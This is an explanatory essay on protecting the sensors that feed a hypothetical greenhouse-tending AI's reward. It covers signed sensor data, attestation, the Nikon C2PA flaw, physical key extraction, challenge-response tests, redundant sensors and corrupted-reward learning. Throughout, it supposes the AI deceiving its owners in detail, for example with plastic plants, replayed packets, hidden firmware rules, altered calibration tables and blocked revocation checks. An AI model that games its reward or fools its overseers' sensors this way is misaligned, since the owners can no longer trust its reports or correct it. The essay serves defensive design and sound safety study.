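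In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988), Simmons reported a complete technical solution after nearly two decades of work at Sandia. The solution chains two or more authentication channels so that each party has to trust only the part it supplied. Everyone can read all the data, and an undetectable forgery would require every party to cooperate. The solution assumes that the sensors work and deals only with what might happen to the data afterwards.

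### Authentication enters the test-ban network

A worldwide test ban adds more parties who may all want to check the data, so a shared key would be even riskier. A Sandia report, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996), recommended public-key methods for monitoring by many countries and advised using them at all critical stations of the planned International Monitoring System. Herrington's *Data surety demonstrations* (1998) described trials of authentication hardware in an existing system and a new one, together with a key management system.

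Sandia's *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes a system much like the greenhouse's. A security token at each station generates the keys, and a certificate authority receives the public ones. The station signs its data in batches called frames. The International Data Centre and national centers check the signatures, consult lists of revoked certificates, and exclude data with failed signatures when detecting events. Stations also authenticate the commands they receive, including commands to recalibrate an instrument. The greenhouse's sensors should do the same, because a mind that could freely recalibrate a camera could distort its images without having to forge them.

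Signatures are only one part of the system. The equipment also sits in a locked vault, cabinet or building with an intrusion switch, and analysts compare each station's signals with those from the rest of the network. Tolk's *Authentication in Arms Control* (2015) explains that inspectors use "authentication" for two related tasks. They need confidence that the equipment reports accurately on the site, and assurance that the data came from that equipment within the right period and was not altered later. Cryptography mostly helps with the second task.

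An early security camera shows why authenticating a sensor's readings also requires protecting its hardware. Skogmo (1989) describes a system that attached a 10-bit authentication value to digitized video. A random guess would be correct once in 1,024 attempts, and the chance of ten correct guesses in a row would be about 1 in 10^30. But an intruder who reached the cable between the camera and the authenticator could insert false pictures and get correct values for all of them, so the paper is mainly about a tamper-resistant box.

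### From smartphones to processor registers

A smartphone has the same weak point between sensor and signer, because software usually handles a reading before anything can sign it. In *I Am a Sensor and I Approve This Message* (2010), Saroiu and Wolman proposed two designs based on the TPM. In the first, a virtual machine isolated from the phone's ordinary software reads the sensors and signs the results. This needs no hardware beyond the TPM, but it depends on the software that isolates the virtual machine. In the second, each sensor contains its own signing hardware. According to their patent, these sensors sign a secure counter's value along with each reading, and their signatures do not depend on how the phone's software is set up. The second design costs more but suits the greenhouse better, because the mind there can rewrite nearly all of the software.

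Most later work kept some trusted software in the path from the sensor. Liu and colleagues built a trusted GPS that runs in an isolated environment on two types of processor. In *SensorGuard-RV* (November 2026), Noori and Shepherd review many successors that protect the sensor's driver, restrict which programs can use the sensor, or encrypt the data on its way to a protected program. These designs depend on correct access rules, which Noori and Shepherd consider fragile. They cite a 2021 case in which insecure settings on some NXP chips let ordinary software bypass the memory protection around the trusted part of the system.

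SensorGuard-RV removes the driver from the trusted path once the sensor is running. Noori and Shepherd built a prototype with a small open-source processor and an accelerometer. When the device starts, trusted firmware configures the accelerometer and sets a switch that cannot be reversed until the next reset. From then on, only a fixed piece of hardware can communicate with the sensor. It takes a four-byte reading, encrypts it and adds a sequence number and a 16-byte authentication tag. Ordinary software carries the 24-byte packet through ordinary memory. At the other end, a new processor instruction checks the packet and writes the reading into a register only if the tag is valid and the sequence number is higher than the last one accepted. Because one instruction does both, there is no gap between checking a reading and using it.

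The keys stay in hardware, where software can't read them. Each time it starts, the hardware draws a random 96-bit number, called an epoch, and combines it with the sequence number in the encryption. Packets from before a reset therefore fail the check, even though the sequence numbers restart. Both ends of the system use the same secret key, so a packet can't prove to an outsider where it came from. To check readings from another machine, the greenhouse owners would need to add a signature.

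The protection adds very little delay. A reading takes 5,191 processor cycles, or about 52 microseconds, to reach the register. Communication with the sensor takes 4,901 of those cycles, and the two encryption engines take 30. The system can process 19,015 readings a second, 5.3% more than a conventional version in which software operates the sensor. This is probably because dedicated hardware replaces slow software polling, although Noori and Shepherd did not test that hardware without the encryption. But the prototype uses about 2.6 times as many logic units as the conventional version, and its estimated power consumption is 368 milliwatts, compared with 118 for the conventional version.

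Noori and Shepherd assume an attacker who controls all software below the processor's most privileged level and can read, alter, reorder or drop packets and reset the device. They trust the sensor, its wiring, the new hardware, the privileged firmware and the program that uses the reading. They exclude physical attacks, as well as attacks that extract the key or manipulate what the sensor measures. This model would cover a mind that runs a greenhouse and is confined to ordinary software, but not one that could rewrite the privileged firmware or tamper with the sensor using its robot arms.

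Noori and Shepherd point out that sequence numbers establish the order of readings but not their age. If a camera worked in the same way, even the confined mind could request a thousand images while the plants were healthy, store the packets, and deliver them one by one as the plants died. Every packet would be genuine and every number higher than the last, so the processor would accept them all until the next reset. A fresh challenge for each image would prevent this. Noori and Shepherd leave a limit on the age of readings to future work.

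### A proof about a sensor readout

Noori and Shepherd tested their prototype with particular altered and incomplete packets. A mathematical proof can rule out every attack a model allows, including ones nobody has thought of. *Cerisier* (Rousseau, Carnier and colleagues, 2026) provides a method for writing such proofs about attested software, with a trusted sensor readout as one example.

One model describes a capability machine, a processor on which a program can use a piece of memory only if it holds an unforgeable token for that memory. A program can have the processor turn it into an enclave, which has exclusive access to its own memory and which other programs can enter only at approved points. The processor can then attest the enclave's identity, based on a hash of its code, to other programs on the same machine.

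In the sensor example, a "reader" enclave confirms that no other program can access the sensor's address. It then writes the number 21 there, to represent initializing the sensor, and provides a way to read the value. A second enclave attests the reader, calls it and doubles the result, much as a protected program might count the plants in a signed image. The main program attests the second enclave and asserts that the answer is 42. All other software on the machine, including the code that starts the enclaves and carries messages between them, can do anything the processor allows.

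Rousseau and colleagues prove that the assertion never fails. The other software can stop the main program from getting an answer, but can't make the program accept a wrong one. They checked the proof by computer as part of a development of about 35,000 lines. The theorem covers arbitrary surrounding code, so that code could be a self-modifying mind, and within the model no amount of intelligence would let it make the assertion fail.

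The model leaves out some important parts of a real greenhouse, including attestation to another machine, which would also require a model of cryptography. A real processor might also differ from the one in the proof. Rousseau and colleagues note that other researchers found errors in the verification of an earlier attestation system, VRASED. The model also has no real input devices. Its sensor is a memory cell that holds 21 because the reader put it there, so the proof covers only what happens after a reading exists.

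## When is a correctly signed reading still false?

A signature protects a reading only from the moment the camera signs it. If the image is already wrong by then, it can pass all six of the verifier's checks and reach the locked reward with a valid signature. News photographers face the same limit with C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity for attaching signed records of origin to pictures and video. DOCMA's *Canon führt Authentizitätssystem für Pressefotografen ein* explains that C2PA mainly confirms that a picture matches its record and came from a particular source, but does not prove that the picture shows reality.

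False information can enter at any point between the signing software and the plant. The list below covers the failures in order, from the signature back to the plant.

### A camera that signed pictures it had not taken

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera with firmware 2.00, released on August 27, 2025. It aimed the service mainly at media organizations and creators who need people to trust their pictures. By September 4, Nikon had confirmed a flaw that photographer Adam Horshack had discovered. One of the camera's functions for combining pictures accepted image data from elsewhere, and the camera signed the result as if it had taken the picture itself.

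Horshack first got a valid signature for a picture from a second camera that had no signing function. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone*, he later got the Z6 III to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. The signed picture was an exact digital copy of the generated image, not a photograph of a screen.

Horshack did not need to break any cryptography. The private key stayed inside the camera, and the hash matched the picture. The camera was running Nikon's own firmware, so an attestation would have reported exactly the software a verifier expected. Buyers of such a camera want a signature to show that its sensor recorded the picture, but here it showed only that the signing program had received the picture from another part of the camera.

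The processor that Noori and Shepherd built avoids this gap because fixed hardware takes each reading and protects it before software can replace it. Greenhouse owners who buy ordinary cameras should look for ones with few features. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* discusses two possible repairs, either rejecting unsigned pictures as ingredients or no longer signing combined pictures. The second is simpler, and a camera that counts tomato plants has little need to combine pictures.

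### Why revocation did not settle the matter

Nikon announced that it had suspended the service on September 5, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025). It later told users it would revoke every certificate issued since the launch. Honest photographers also lost their proof of origin, because a signature from an affected camera no longer showed whether the camera had taken the picture.

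The suspension stopped new cameras from getting certificates, but cameras that already had one could keep signing until their owners connected them to Nikon's online service. An owner could therefore keep signing false pictures by staying offline.

Revocation also works only if the person checking a picture finds out about it. The open-source C2PA software could look up whether a certificate had been revoked, but the available checking tools did not do so by default. When Horshack forced the lookup, his false pictures correctly failed. He asked the developers of c2patool, one such tool, to make the lookup automatic. *Photo news*, a column on the German technology site heise online, doubted that C2PA had planned for a global recall of certificates at all, but the more immediate problem was that the tools left the existing lookup off by default.

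The live lookup was still off by default in November 2026, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Settings reference* for the open-source library. Without the lookup, the library relies on any certificate status information in the file itself. That information may be missing, because the library does not collect it by default when it signs a file, or it may date from before the revocation. A program that keeps the default settings can therefore accept a picture that a stricter program rejects.

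A website that handles pictures from strangers might reasonably leave the lookup off, because the lookup needs a network connection and can make the checking program contact an address from an untrusted file. The greenhouse's owners, however, know which manufacturer issued their certificates and can always require a live answer. They also need to treat a missing answer as a failure, because the verifier's messages cross the mind's network and the mind could otherwise block the lookup to keep using a revoked camera.

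Nikon's repair also took a long time. In *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*, heise online expected a full fix to need new firmware, for which Nikon had given no date. The firmware 2.01 fixes listed in What Digital Camera's *Nikon Z6 lll gets shooting boost* concern exposure, autofocus and continuous shooting rather than signing. When Canon began introducing its own system in 2026, DOCMA still described Nikon as working on C2PA functions.

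### Approved code and unsigned calibration

The Nikon flaw was apparently an accident. Someone could also deliberately put harmful code into a sensor's firmware before the manufacturer signs it. In *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, Hallyburton and Pajic (2026) examine this problem for LiDAR sensors, which measure distances with laser pulses. They altered a sensor's firmware in a closed test with help from its manufacturer, Ouster, so their work does not show a flaw in the sensors that Ouster sells. But their reasons for thinking such code could get past ordinary protections apply to many sensors.

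A manufacturer's signature on firmware shows that the manufacturer approved it and that nobody changed it afterwards. If a contractor has already hidden harmful code in the firmware, the manufacturer will sign that code along with the rest. Someone who steals the signing key can also sign harmful code. Attestation doesn't catch the harmful code either, because it compares the running code with an approved list that includes the harmful version. Some sensors also lack the main computer's protections. If a sensor never proves what code it is running, the computer has to accept its readings without checking that code.

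In the greenhouse, the mind might be the contractor. Suppose the owners ask it to write an update that helps the cameras cope with low light, and the mind adds a rule that makes brown leaves look slightly greener in the images. If the owners approve the update without noticing the rule, every later attestation will confirm that the cameras are running the approved code. Hallyburton and Pajic recommend independent firmware audits. The owners would need auditors who do not rely on the mind's explanation of the code.

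Even these checks often miss calibration data. Every sensor chip is slightly different, so a camera uses a table of corrections to turn the chip's raw numbers into accurate colors. Hallyburton and Pajic note that code signing typically covers the main firmware but not calibration tables, configuration values or other data that technicians can change in the field. Keeping this data in separate files lets technicians recalibrate a sensor without asking the manufacturer to approve new software.

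A small change to such a table could be enough to mislead the greenhouse's reward. Suppose a yellowing leaf has red, green and blue values of (180, 170, 60). If someone changes the correction for red from 1.0 to 0.6, the camera records

(180 × 0.6, 170, 60) = (108, 170, 60),

which is a healthy-looking green. The firmware is unchanged, so its hash still matches.

The owners could add a hash of the calibration table to each signed record. Each camera has its own table, so they couldn't check every camera against the same approved hash. The manufacturer would have to sign each camera's table, and somebody the owners trust would have to approve later changes. A color card on the bench would provide another check, as long as the mind did not repaint it.

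Even the time in a signed record may be wrong. Canon warns that the date and time its cameras record come from an internal clock and may not match the moment of capture. A timestamp from an outside authority can show that a record existed by a certain time, but the picture could be older. The greenhouse verifier avoids relying on the clock by sending a new challenge for each image.

### When the adversary has the device

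All of these checks assume that the camera's private key stays secret. In 2025, researchers published several physical attacks on trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor meant to keep programs safe from other software on the same machine. Two of them, WireTap and TEE.fail, recovered attestation keys from servers in the researchers' possession, using equipment that cost less than about $1,000. Someone with such a key can produce valid attestations for code that is not running in a protected environment. The processors' makers generally exclude this kind of physical attack from what they promise to prevent.

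A camera's security chip may store its key differently, so these attacks might not work on it. But they show that even a sound attestation protocol can fail when an adversary has the device and enough time to study it, as the greenhouse mind does. Because each camera has its own key, one stolen key would not compromise the other cameras, but the owners should still keep them all out of reach of the robot arms.

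### Signals that fool the sensor

A sensor can run code that no one has tampered with, keep its key secret, and still report something false, because it infers the state of the world from a physical signal that someone else may be able to imitate. Hallyburton and Pajic review several examples. Sound can disturb the sensors that measure motion, projected light can mislead a camera, and carefully timed laser pulses can make a LiDAR report objects that do not exist. In each case, the sensor converts a real signal into numbers, and a signature on those numbers would be valid.

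The greenhouse has many sensors of this kind. Someone with no knowledge of cryptography could make the whole greenhouse seem warm by pointing a lamp at a thermometer, or make the air seem moist by wrapping a wet cloth around a humidity sensor.

Some signal attacks are difficult against moving targets. Hallyburton and Pajic note that false laser pulses need precise aim and timing, and that the attacker must keep sending them for as long as the deception lasts. These difficulties protect a passing car more than a greenhouse, where the sensors stay in one place and the mind can practice on them every day. Interference such as blinding a sensor with a bright light is easier to carry out but usually also easier to notice.

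### A real scene that misleads

In a staged scene, even the signal is genuine, because the light reaching the lens does come from the photograph or plastic plant. As Everitt and colleagues point out, the camera still shows whatever is in front of it, and that is all its signature can prove.

Using the earlier notation, let *S*₁ be a greenhouse with a living tomato plant on bench 7 and *S*₂ one with a plastic plant there. The camera's condition, *c*, is the same and entirely normal in both. If the plastic plant is good enough,

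*f*(*S*₁, *c*) = *f*(*S*₂, *c*) = *O*.

The verifier receives the same image in both cases, with an equally valid signature. Any rule that uses only the image and its signature must therefore accept both or reject both. A longer key would make no difference. In practice, two images are never identical, but the mind only has to make them similar enough that the plant-counting program treats them alike.

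The owners need to observe something else that differs between the two greenhouses, such as depth. Some Sony cameras record depth information when they take a picture, and Sony's Camera Verify service uses it to check that the camera photographed a solid object rather than a screen or a print. Sony opened the service to individual photographers on December 2, 2026, according to Mynavi News' *ソニー、写真が実際にカメラで撮影されたことを証明する「Camera Verify」。個人でも利用可能に* (2026), which adds that the check does not guarantee that what a picture shows is true.

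That version of the service covers only still pictures. PetaPixel's *Sony's Camera Verify Website Now Supports Authenticated Video Sharing* (2026) describes a version for newsrooms in which a depth map changes along with the video, which is closer to what a greenhouse would need. It would detect a photograph taped in front of the lens, but not a plastic plant with the same depth as a real one.

Context can also make a staged picture less convincing. The heise online column argues that photographing a screen is not enough to defeat C2PA, because a signed record can also show who took the picture, where and when. If the record shows that a picture of the American president was taken in a German village, few people will believe the photographer was at the White House. This helps with news pictures, but it offers the greenhouse's owners little protection. When the mind puts a plastic plant on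 bench 7, the signed record will correctly show that the right camera took the picture in the right place at the right time.

### Sending a challenge into the scene

Everitt and colleagues suggest, in a footnote, that we can understand the relationship between the world and an observation by asking how the observation would respond if someone changed a feature that matters. If the tomato plant died, the picture from an unobstructed camera would change, but a camera with a photograph in front of its lens would keep showing a healthy plant. They also note that this relationship is hard to test because its input is a state of the world. The owners can run a reward program on any number of sample images, but they can't put the greenhouse into whatever state they like.

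They can make small changes, though. An active sensor, such as radar or LiDAR, sends out a signal and measures what comes back. *PyCRA*, a 2015 paper by Shoukry, Martin and colleagues, turns this into a test by having the sensor stop transmitting at random moments. A genuine echo stops too, so if the sensor still receives a signal, something else must be producing it. An attacker could try to guess when the silences will come. If half of the moments are silent and the attacker has to guess each one independently, the chance of getting 20 right in a row is

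(1/2)^20 ≈ 1 in 1,000,000.

The attacker does better by reacting than by guessing. The test relies on the time any device needs to notice that the signal has stopped and switch off its own. In *Sampling Race* (2016), Shin, Son and colleagues showed that this delay may be too short, because a sensor takes measurements at intervals and an attacker with faster equipment can react before the next one. They applied PyCRA's method to a medical device that counts drops of intravenous fluid and fooled it with a cheap microcontroller and a few simple components.

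If *T* is the time between the start of a challenge and the sensor's next measurement, and *τ* is the attacker's reaction time, the test is reliable only when

*τ* > *T*.

An ordinary camera does poorly by this standard. At 30 images a second, up to 33 milliseconds can pass before the next image, while a fast screen can redraw in about 4 milliseconds. The greenhouse's owners would need a faster camera or a response that is hard to compute as well as unpredictable.

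Light offers a way to do this with cameras, which normally send out no signal of their own. In *Noise-Coded Illumination for Forensic and Photometric Video Analysis* (2025), Michael, Hao and colleagues slightly vary the brightness of the lamps in a room, following a secret code that looks like random noise. Any video of the room then contains traces of the code. Someone who knows the code can recover a rough picture of how each lamp lit the scene and look for parts of the video that do not match.

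In the greenhouse, the verifier could control several lamps and change them unpredictably while the cameras recorded. The mind would have to have no control over the lamps, or it would know each challenge in advance. The results for different fakes would then be as follows.

| What replaces the living plant | Depth check | Random changes to the lamps |
|---|---|---|
| An old recording inserted before the camera signs | Misses it if the recording includes depth | Catches it, because the recording does not respond |
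| A print in front of the lens | Catches it, because the print is flat | Misses it if only brightness changes, but may catch it if shadows should move |
| A screen in front of the lens | Catches it, because the screen is flat | Catches it only if the screen responds too slowly or inaccurately |
| A plastic plant | Misses it | Misses it, because plastic reflects light and casts shadows too |

The plastic plant passes because brightness and shadows have little to do with whether a plant is alive. A better challenge would test for something only living plants do. Leaves with working chlorophyll give off a faint red glow under suitable light, and the glow changes as photosynthesis adjusts. A camera with the right filter could detect that change after a random flash. The mind would then need something that photosynthesizes, and growing a tomato plant might be easier than building a convincing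 substitute. The mind could still pass with a healthy weed, so the owners would have to check the species too.

### A tag inside the object

Roger Dearnaley has proposed a way to check which object is in front of a camera. He was addressing a thought experiment in which an AI guards a diamond in a vault and might deceive the cameras that watch it. He suggests hiding a small electronic tag inside the diamond. The tag would be powered by light and hold a cryptographic secret. A laser would continually send it challenges, and a high-speed camera would record its answers.

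The tag would use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it holds the secret without revealing it. One well-known method gives the tag a secret number *x* and publishes *X* = *g*^*x* (mod *p*), where *g* and *p* are public numbers chosen so that nobody can feasibly work out *x* from *X*. In each round, the tag picks a random number *r* and sends *t* = *g*^*r*. The verifier replies with a random challenge *k*, and the tag answers with *s* = *r* + *kx*. The verifier then checks that

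*g*^*s* = *t* × *X*^*k* (mod *p*).

The tag commits to *t* before it receives *k*, so an impostor without *x* can prepare an answer to only one possible challenge. The random *r* hides *x* from anyone who watches the exchange.

To replace the diamond, the AI would have to extract the secret, move the tag into a fake or redirect the tag's signals, and do so between one camera frame and the next. Dearnaley accepts that this is physically possible but thinks designers could make it extremely hard. He is unsure whether the idea would extend to anything much more complicated than a diamond in a vault.

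Redirecting the signals may be the easiest of the three. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a thousandth of a second, so if a device relayed the tag's answers from the next room, the extra delay would be too short to detect even with a camera that takes 1,000 frames a second. The verifier would need separate equipment that could time the replies to within a few billionths of a second. The AI would still have to install the relay without interrupting the exchange.

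Paul Christiano, replying to Dearnaley, agrees that cryptography would help a lot against an AI that intercepts signals on their way to a data center, though he would not want safety to depend entirely on protecting sensors. He considers the tagging step the weak point. The tag proves only its own presence, and only a physical attachment connects it to the diamond. If someone removes it from the diamond, the hardware has to detect the removal and destroy the secret. That requires sensors inside the tag, which the AI may also be able to fool.

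This weakness is worse for tomatoes than for diamonds, because a plant can die without moving, and a tag in its stem would still answer every challenge correctly. The owners could add a sensor that measures sap flow and have the tag sign its readings, but the mind might then pump water through a dead stem.

Somebody also has to attach the tags. If the mind's robot arms do it, the mind can put the first tag into a plastic plant. If people do it, they can inspect each seedling first, and the tag later helps to show that the plant passed inspection. They would have to inspect and tag every replacement plant too.

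Tags would still prevent some simpler tricks. Without them, a mind with one healthy plant might carry it from bench to bench, just ahead of the verifier's requests, and collect the reward for 40. If each plant had its own tag, the verifier would notice the same plant reappearing.

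## Can independent sensors and outside world models expose a false picture?

Several sources of evidence together can expose a lie that any one of them would miss, provided that the mind doesn't control too many of them. A signed photograph of a plastic tomato plant can pass every check, but the plant takes no carbon dioxide from the air and no water from its pot. If the greenhouse owners also measured carbon dioxide and water use, they would see that something was wrong on bench 7.

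### How many lying sensors the owners can tolerate

Suppose five perfectly accurate thermometers hang in the greenhouse, the true temperature is 24 degrees, and the mind wants the owners to believe it is 31.

| Thermometers the mind controls | Readings | Result of a majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 24, 24, 24, 31, 31 | 24, which is correct |
| Three | 24, 24, 31, 31, 31 | 31, and the two honest thermometers look like the liars |
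| Five | 31, 31, 31, 31, 31 | 31, with no sign of disagreement |

A majority vote among five thermometers gives the right answer even if two report false temperatures. If three report the same false temperature, the owners get the wrong answer and may also discard the two accurate thermometers. Detecting that something is wrong requires only one accurate thermometer, because its reading will differ from the false ones. But if any disagreement stops the mind's reward, a competitor can stop the reward by corrupting one thermometer.

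Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, extend this reasoning to sensors that measure different things. They describe a system by a list of numbers, *x*, which changes by a known linear rule, and write the sensors' reports as *y*:

*x*(*t* + 1) = *Ax*(*t*) and *y*(*t*) = *Cx*(*t*) + *e*(*t*).

Here *A* determines how the system changes from one moment to the next, and *C* determines what the sensors would report if they were all correct. The error in each reading is given by *e*, which is zero for every correct sensor and can be any size for the others. Engineers call a system observable if a series of correct readings is enough to work out its state. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, prove that the owners can always recover the true state despite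 false readings from up to *s* sensors if, and only if, the system would stay observable no matter which 2*s* sensors were removed.

The number is 2*s* because corrupted sensors can make a false state look as plausible as the true one. Suppose only 2*s* sensors can tell a healthy greenhouse from a dying one. In a dying greenhouse, the mind makes *s* of them report what they would show in a healthy one. In a healthy greenhouse, an attacker could produce the same readings by corrupting the other *s*, so nobody can tell from the readings which has happened. With one more honest sensor that can tell the two states apart, the readings would differ.

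What each sensor can reveal matters as well as how many there are. Let *u* be the temperature of the air and *v* the temperature of the soil, both measured in degrees above the temperature outside. Suppose that over an hour the soil stays the same, while the air keeps half its own warmth and gains a quarter of the soil's:

*u*(*t* + 1) = 0.5*u*(*t*) + 0.25*v*(*t*) and *v*(*t* + 1) = *v*(*t*).

If an air thermometer reads 8 and then 9, the soil must be at (9 − 0.5 × 8) / 0.25 = 20. One air thermometer is therefore enough to work out both temperatures, but a soil thermometer gives no information about the air. Suppose the owners have three air thermometers and two soil thermometers. Removing any two would leave at least one air thermometer, so the system can tolerate one thermometer with false readings. Removing four might leave only a soil thermometer, so it can't tolerate two. With five air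 thermometers, it could tolerate two.

Fawzi and colleagues prove that no system can tolerate false readings from half or more of its sensors, and that almost all linear systems can tolerate any smaller number. The greenhouse above is an exception. Such exceptions may be common, because engineers often build systems in which some parts don't affect others.

Recovering the state can also take a lot of computation. The ideal method looks for the smallest group of corrupted sensors that would explain all the readings, and nobody knows an efficient way to do this in general. Fawzi and colleagues offer a faster method that minimizes the total size of the errors instead of the number of corrupted sensors, but it can fail where the ideal method would succeed. Working out how many corrupted sensors a system tolerates may also require a separate calculation for every possible group of sensors. *On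 the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem* (2021) identifies a class of linear systems for which this is much quicker. *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) extends the 2*s* condition to some nonlinear systems, which matters because living plants rarely behave linearly.

All of these results assume a limit on the number of compromised sensors. Fawzi and colleagues also assume that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout, which they consider realistic when taking over a new sensor is slow compared with estimating the state. The greenhouse mind has robot arms and plenty of time to take over more sensors, so its owners would need some physical reason to believe that it can reach only two of the five thermometers.

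### What makes sensors independent

A majority vote works well only if corrupting one sensor doesn't help to corrupt the next. Suppose each of five thermometers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly reading 31. The chance of a false majority is about 0.9%, and with eleven thermometers it falls to about 0.03%. Now suppose there is also a 2% chance that a bad software update makes every thermometer read 31. Extra thermometers of the same kind don't reduce that 2%. An adversary makes the problem worse because it will look for whatever the sensors have in common.

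| What the sensors share | One act that fools them all | A more independent choice |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | Putting a plastic plant in front of five cameras | A camera, a carbon dioxide meter and a scale under the pot |
| Maker | Hiding harmful code in one firmware update | Makers that share no software or chips |
| Location | Pointing a lamp at a shelf of thermometers | Thermometers in several places, some beyond the robot arms' reach |
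| Key | Stealing the key that signs for every sensor | A separate key inside each sensor |

Sensors can also share less obvious sources of error. Two brands may use the same chip, or one technician may calibrate every instrument against the same faulty reference. If the owners let the mind maintain all the sensors, the differences between them offer little protection.

Sensors probably guard best against staged scenes when they rely on different physics. To make a plastic plant pass as real on all three instruments in the first row, the mind might need a pump that removes carbon dioxide in daylight and a heater that dries the pot at the right speed. The faked readings would also have to stay consistent with one another as the weather changed.

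The owners can't simply take a vote among such different instruments, however, because they can't directly compare a photograph with a weight in grams. They need a model of how a living plant should affect both.

### A model that the mind cannot edit

An outside world model is a second model, running on a computer that the mind can't change, that predicts what each sensor should report. The difference between a reading and its prediction is the residual:

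*r* = *y* − *ŷ*.

Fawzi and colleagues explain that engineers have long used residuals to find faulty parts. Traditional methods generally use a separate residual for each way the system can fail, which becomes impractical when an attacker may control any combination of sensors. If between one and five of 40 sensors are compromised, there are 760,098 possible groups of compromised sensors. An outside model may still be useful as a general alarm that doesn't identify which sensors are compromised.

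Suppose the greenhouse has 40 pots, each on its own scale. The model predicts that a living plant will lose 30 grams of water during a sunny hour, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 grams. If the owners set the alarm to go off when a reading differs from the prediction by more than 60 grams, about 0.27% of genuine readings will trigger it. With 12 readings a day from each pot, the owners will get about 1.3 false alarms a day. Raising the limit to 80 grams reduces this to roughly one a month, but also lets the mind tell bigger lies without triggering the alarm.

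Neither limit would catch a plastic plant quickly. If its pot loses only 5 grams an hour, the residual averages 25 grams, well below the alarm. But over 100 hours, the standard deviation of the average residual falls to 20/√100 = 2 grams, so an average of 25 grams would be very hard to explain by chance. The owners should check long averages as well as individual readings.

A more careful mind could use a small heater to dry the pot almost as fast as a living plant would. If the drying rate came within 2 grams an hour of the plant's, 100 hours of readings would not clearly reveal the difference. A much longer average might, but only if the model's own predictions weren't wrong by a similar amount, and the tomatoes might have died long before then. If the mind controlled the readings, it could do even better by estimating the outside model's prediction, adding random noise, and reporting the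 result whatever was in the pot. Signed readings prevent this and force the mind to act on the pot or the scale.

The owners can also hide test signals in the greenhouse's inputs. Each hour, the verifier might secretly choose either to add 10 grams to a pot's usual water supply or to withhold 10 grams. Let *w* be +1 when it adds water and −1 when it withholds water. The outside model ignores these changes, and the verifier multiplies each residual by *w* and averages the results. If the readings are genuine, the average should be close to 10 grams. If the mind substitutes last month's readings, the average should be close to zero, since this month's choices can't affect those readings. After 100 hours, the difference is five times the standard deviation of the average.

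Stronger signals would give a quicker answer but disturb the plants more. As with the coded lamps, the mind must not control the signal, so the verifier would need its own valve. Even then, a plastic plant in a real pot would pass the test, since the water really does enter the pot. So would a false reading that the mind makes by adding something to the true weight.

A large residual doesn't show that anybody has lied, either. The plant may be sick, or the mind may have found a better way to water it that the outside model doesn't account for. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) offers a way to separate measurement errors from real changes in a system by treating them as different kinds of intervention in a network of causes. For instance, the pots should dry faster if the air really gets hotter, but at the usual rate if only the thermometer is wrong. This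 reasoning helps most with accidental faults, because a mind that knew about it could also dry the pots to make a false temperature look real.

### Learning from a reward that may be corrupt

The methods so far assume that most sensors are honest or that the owners have a good model. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, ask what an agent can learn about its true reward without such help. In each state *s*, meaning each situation the agent can be in, there is a true reward *Ṙ*(*s*) between 0 and 1. A corruption function *C* turns it into the reward that the agent observes:

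*R̂*(*s*) = *C*ₛ(*Ṙ*(*s*)).

Their "no free lunch" theorem applies when any true reward and any corruption are possible. They measure failure by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than the best possible behavior would earn. Whatever the agent does, its worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror image that has the same observations but reversed true rewards. Suppose the greenhouse mind observes a reward of 0.8 for tending plants and 1 for covering the lens.

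| | Observed reward | True reward in one world | True reward in its mirror image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tending plants | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Covering the lens | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The true rewards in each row add up to 1, so any behavior that does well in one world does equally badly in the other. The observed rewards alone can't rule out the mirror world, though anyone who knows why people build greenhouses would reject it.

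Everitt and colleagues construct cases where an agent does almost as badly as possible even under plausible assumptions that should help it. Certain states are known to be safe, only a few others are corrupt, and the agent can go wherever it likes and easily find high rewards. With 100 risky states, its average regret still approaches 0.99 out of 1. This can happen even to an agent that tries to maximize the true reward, because it learns about each state's reward only while it is in that state. If covering the lens produces a false reward of 1, nothing the agent observes elsewhere contradicts it.

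Learning becomes possible when the agent can get evidence about one state while it is in another, which Everitt and colleagues call decoupled feedback. Suppose at most *q* states corrupt the evidence the agent receives in them. The agent can then learn the true reward of every state if it can get evidence about each one either from a state it knows to be safe or from more than 2*q* different states. In the second case, it takes a majority vote. If two states may be corrupt, it needs evidence from at least five, so that the accurate reports outnumber the false ones.

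In the greenhouse, people in an office might review a record of what the mind did yesterday and judge whether covering the lens was a good idea. The mind can't distort that judgment just by covering its lens today. Everitt and colleagues consider careful human evaluations and stories about good and bad behavior promising for this reason. Watching a supervisor act is less reliable, because the agent may misperceive the supervisor when it most needs accurate information.

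The guarantee is weaker in practice than it sounds. The agent may have to explore for a very long time. The proof's upper limit is about 21 billion steps for an environment with ten states, four actions and at most five steps on average between any two states. If all the evidence is corrupt in a consistent way, the agent can't tell this from a world with no corruption. The result also applies to an agent that wants its true reward. A greenhouse mind that wants a high score from its locked component has no reason to take the vote, so the owners would have to build the vote into the verifier.

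Everitt and colleagues also propose a method for agents without decoupled feedback. The agent chooses at random among all states whose observed reward is high enough, rather than choosing the state with the highest. If good states are common and at most 0.1% of all states are corrupt, its average regret is at most about 0.06. This works because the agent no longer seeks out the highest observed reward, which is often false. But the method restricts how the agent chooses its actions, and a self-modifying mind could remove that restriction unless the builders locked it too.

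### Two reasons for the same prediction

The outside model's internal calculations might offer another kind of evidence. Suppose the owners run the model on each plan the mind proposes, and for one plan it predicts that the cameras will show 40 healthy plants. It could predict this because the plan keeps the plants alive or because the plan fools the cameras. The predicted readings would be the same in both cases, but the calculations might differ.

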